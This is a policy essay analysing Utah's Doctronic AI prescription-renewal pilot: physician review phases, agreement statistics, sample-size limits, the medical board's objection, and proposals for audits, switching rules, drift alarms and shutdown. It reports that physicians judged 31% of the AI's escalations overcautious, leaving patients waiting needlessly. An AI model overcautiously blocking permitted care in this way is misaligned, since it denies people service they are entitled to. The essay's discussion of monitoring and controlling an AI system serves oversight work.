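Published accounts differ on how much physicians must review in Utah's Doctronic refill pilot. Medical Economics (2026) reported that physicians would review the first 250 decisions in each drug class, but the signed agreement set 250 patients in total. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the state later changed the rule, and each group of medicines now needs 250 prescriptions of its own before it can advance. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a 10% sample in phase two, but under the signed agreement physicians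 review every renewal in that phase and sampling begins in phase three.

The plan does not include silent running. Doctronic's main evidence beforehand came from 500 urgent-care video consultations, in which its AI's treatment plans matched the clinicians' in 99.2% of cases. Treating urgent-care patients is a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a drug for another three months. Physicians could catch the system's mistakes in phase one, but they were reviewing a decision the AI had already made, which makes automation bias more likely.

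### The first five months

Utah published results in May 2026. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician. The reviewing physician agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, before deciding on the rest, which a second physician then reviewed. According to Fierce Healthcare, at least one of the two physicians accepted the renewal in 97% of cases. Physicians judged 31% of the clinical escalations overcautious.

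These percentages are easier to compare as numbers per 1,000 requests.

| What happened | Requests per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal, first physician agreed | 655 |
| AI recommended renewal, only the second physician agreed | 43 |
| AI recommended renewal, neither physician agreed | 22 |
| AI escalated, physician agreed | 193 |
| AI escalated, physician thought it overcautious | 87 |

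The 97% figure is biased in the AI's favor because only the disputed renewals got a second opinion, which could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. The second physicians accepted about two thirds of the disputed renewals, well below the 91% that the first physicians accepted overall, which suggests that many of the disputed cases were doubtful.

The 22 renewals that neither physician accepted were not necessarily harmful errors, since a doctor who wants a blood test first may get a normal result and renew the drug anyway. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had received no reports of serious safety incidents, and Doctronic had rated the disagreements between its system and clinicians as minor-to-moderate risk at most. An outside team that tried to misuse the system found potential vulnerabilities, but the state judged that the safeguards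 made harm to typical users unlikely.

The 87 overcautious escalations are false stops, because these patients waited for a physician they didn't need. The state's AI office welcomed caution in a new system and wrote that "we aren't rushing" to reduce it. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more. The extra approvals would be cases the AI used to escalate, so the agreement rate for its earlier approvals would be poor evidence about the new ones.

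### Weaknesses in the test

The reviewers were physicians employed by Doctronic, which wants to leave phase one. They also judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI had failed to ask about a fainting spell, the physician might have approved the renewal for the same reason it did. Independent physicians could test for this by interviewing a random sample of the patients.

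In March 2026, *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* criticised the lack of a plan for independent evaluation. The state has since started such an evaluation, and the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the medical board, also lists outside validation of the company's data. The presentation reports that physicians agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. This is a sensible standard, but to measure it fairly, two physicians must separately judge the same randomly chosen cases, including cases where the first physician accepted the AI's recommendation.

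The sample is also small. Even if physicians found no serious errors among the first 250 patients, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1.2%. A system that made a serious error in one case out of 500 would have a 61% chance of making none in 250 cases. Phase two is a much stronger test because the same system would have only about an 8% chance of making no serious errors in all 1,250 cases. If none were found, the upper bound on the error rate would fall to 0.24%.

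Requiring 250 prescriptions in each group of medicines is an improvement, because vitamin renewals no longer count as evidence for moving blood thinners to the next phase. If the groups are the nine drug classes in the agreement, phase one will cover 2,250 prescriptions. But finding no errors in a group still leaves an upper bound of 1.2% on its error rate, which may be acceptable for allergy tablets and too high for blood thinners.

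The signed agreement names the measures for each phase, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no passing threshold. The state's later guidance says its clinical pilots usually require a numeric agreement rate. The state must also approve the move to phase two, and a missed benchmark "stops the advance".

### The medical board's objection

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) urged the state to suspend the pilot immediately, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. The board had learned of the pilot only after it launched. It argued that a clinician must reassess the patient at every renewal, and that patients who keep renewing without reassessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

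The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) said that the pilot already met the normal standard of care because a physician reviewed every renewal, and that the state could modify or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks.

This is a good reason not to suspend phase one, but it doesn't address the board's concern about renewals without a physician. Agreement rates may not capture everything a physician contributes. For example, doctors use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in for check-ups, and patients could miss those visits even if an AI made the right decision on every renewal. The agreement reduces this risk by limiting how many renewals a patient can have before seeing a clinician.

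The state and the board have since set up a joint working group. In July, ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported that Doctronic expected to move to fully automated renewals soon. But about seven months after launch, the pilot was still in phase one. The pilot's 12-month term ran to October 2026, and any extension needed a new decision by the state.

Utah expanded the programme in October, approving three more pilots that could eventually provide care without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*). Outside evaluators will help to vet new proposals. In November the state published a draft law on clinical AI (Nonalgorithmic, 2026, *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement*). Under the draft, a review is "meaningful" only if a licensed clinician evaluates the specific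 output before it reaches the patient. The reviews in phases two and three of the Doctronic pilot would not qualify, because the prescription goes out before the clinician reviews it.

### Rules for moving back

The signed agreement has no rule for returning to an earlier phase. The state can demand a plan to fix a problem, and it can end the pilot at any time, but officials may hesitate to end it over a modest rise in errors.

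Factories have long had a standard way to reduce inspection in stages and restore it. ISO 2859-1, an international standard for inspecting samples from batches of goods, has three levels of inspection and fixed rules for switching between them. Suppose a buyer receives batches of 2,000 parts and sets the quality limit at 1% defective. Under normal inspection, the buyer tests 125 parts and accepts the batch if no more than three are defective. Tightened inspection allows only two defective parts out of 125, and reduced inspection requires testing only 50 parts.

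| Switch | What triggers it |
|---|---|
| Normal to tightened | Two batches fail out of five or fewer in a row |
| Tightened to normal | Five batches in a row pass |
| Normal to reduced | At least 10 to 15 good batches in a row, steady production and the consent of the person in charge |
| Reduced to normal | One batch fails, or production becomes irregular |
| Tightened to a complete stop | Five batches fail under tightened inspection |

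A supplier with 1% defective parts fails normal inspection on about 4% of batches. If the defect rate rises to 4%, about 74% of batches fail, and the supplier will usually be on tightened inspection within three batches. Two failures are enough to tighten inspection, without any debate about their cause, but relaxing it requires a long good record and someone's consent.

A prescription programme could use similar rules. Suppose physicians review renewals in batches of 500, and a batch fails if it contains two or more serious errors. The programme moves forward one stage after ten batches in a row pass, and back one stage if two out of five fail.

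| True rate of serious errors | Batches that fail | Chance that the first ten all pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 3% | 76% |
| 0.2% | 26% | 5% |
| 0.5% | 71% | Almost none |

If the rate later rose to 0.5%, the programme would have an 80% chance of moving back within three batches. Moving forward would take at least 5,000 renewals, 20 times as many as in the original phase one.

These rules need two changes for serious harms. If a renewal seriously injures a patient, that type of renewal should stop at once, without waiting for another failure. The speed of the audit also matters more, because an auditor finds errors only after they have taken effect, while a buyer who finds a bad batch can refuse it.

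### How soon an audit notices a rise in errors

Suppose a workflow handles 1,000 items a week without review, and its error rate rises from 0.5% to 1.5%, which adds ten errors a week. The team checks a random sample of 800 items and raises an alarm if it finds eight or more errors. At the old rate, it would expect four errors and have about a 5% chance of a false alarm. At the new rate, it would expect 12 and have a 91% chance of noticing the rise.

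| Share audited | Items checked per week | Weeks to check 800 | Extra errors in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 80 | 800 |
| 5% | 50 | 16 | 160 |
| 10% | 100 | 8 | 80 |
| 50% | 500 | 1.6 | 16 |

The team doesn't have to wait for all 800 items. It can act as soon as the eighth error appears, which would take about 530 items on average. Detecting a smaller rise would take more checks. If the rate only doubled, to 1%, the team would need to check about 2,500 items for similar reliability.

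Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, objects that pilots like Utah's make human review episodic rather than continuous. How much this matters depends on the size of the audit. Suppose Doctronic renewed 2,000 prescriptions a month and made ten serious errors each month. A 5% audit would find one error every two months on average, and a 10% audit would find one a month. At 200 renewals a month, a 5% audit would cover only ten. A small programme should therefore set a minimum number of renewals to check, as well as a percentage.

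A team can also start with a large audit and shrink it as the record grows. If it checks half the items for the first two months and 10% after that, it will notice an early problem quickly without having to run a large audit forever. Extra checks on risky items are useful too, but the team should count them separately, because including them would make the overall error rate look too high.

### Changed inputs and new versions

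Some warning signs appear long before an audit has found enough errors to reveal a problem. If the AI normally recommends renewal for 72% of 1,000 weekly requests, random variation should leave the figure between about 69% and 75% in most weeks. A jump to 78% would stand out within a week, without anyone reviewing individual cases. It might mean that healthier patients had started using the service, or that the pharmacy database had stopped reporting changed doses. The team would need to investigate to find the cause.

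A new version of the system needs its own evidence. In an article that TechTarget quotes, the health law scholar Michelle Mello warns of "scope creep", in which a vendor makes large changes to an approved tool without the same scrutiny. Doctronic left injectable drugs off its list for safety and hopes to add some later. Those drugs and any cases that the AI used to escalate should start in phase one, even if tablets have reached phase three.

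Smaller updates don't have to start from the beginning. The team can run the new version silently beside the old one and have people judge the cases where the two versions differ. If the versions agree on 97% of 2,000 cases, that leaves 60 to review. The comparison shows whether the update has made things worse, but it misses errors that both versions make, so the random audit has to continue.

### Stopping and undoing

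The team should be able to stop the system without stopping the service, for example by sending every new case to a person. The switch to human review can be automatic. Claude Code, for example, goes back to asking the user after repeated blocks. Staff should test the switch before they need it.

Stopping new errors doesn't correct old ones. If a physician reviews a renewal within an hour, the pharmacy may be able to cancel it before the patient collects the drug. A monthly audit may find the same error only after the patient has taken the drug for several weeks. In its reply to the medical board, the state promised that clinicians would review phase two renewals "soon after" the system issues them, but the signed agreement sets no deadline. Setting a one-day deadline and limiting renewals to 30 days during that phase would both help.

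When an audit finds an error, the team also has to look for others like it. Doctronic's agreement requires a log of every decision point. If an auditor found that the system had overlooked a dangerous combination of two drugs, the company could use the log to find and contact everyone taking both. Without such records, the company would correct the one prescription found in a 5% audit and leave perhaps 19 others with the same error uncorrected.

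### People who can take over again

Someone has to receive the alarms and have the authority to act on them. In Utah, every prescription the AI renews carries a licensed physician's name, but that doesn't ensure the physician can do either. Under the signed agreement, the state's licensing division won't discipline physicians merely for being the named prescriber on renewals that rely on the AI, provided they had no direct contact with the patient. Patients can still sue. A better person to receive the alarms would be someone who sees the audit results every week and can pause the system without the sales department's approval.

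Restoring a checkpoint also takes staff. If full review takes 100 hours a week, a team that has kept one reviewer for 40 hours can check only 40% of the items, and the backlog grows every week. The team needs a plan for this shortage, such as reviewing the riskiest items first and accepting fewer new ones until it has more reviewers.

The remaining reviewers will lose their skills if they never use them, as Bainbridge warned about plant operators. Audits give them some practice, especially if they decide each case before seeing the system's answer. The team could also bring back full review for one day every three months, with a few seeded errors among the real items. This would show how many errors the reviewers still catch and how long the queue gets. At 200 items a day, it would take about 20 hours of work.
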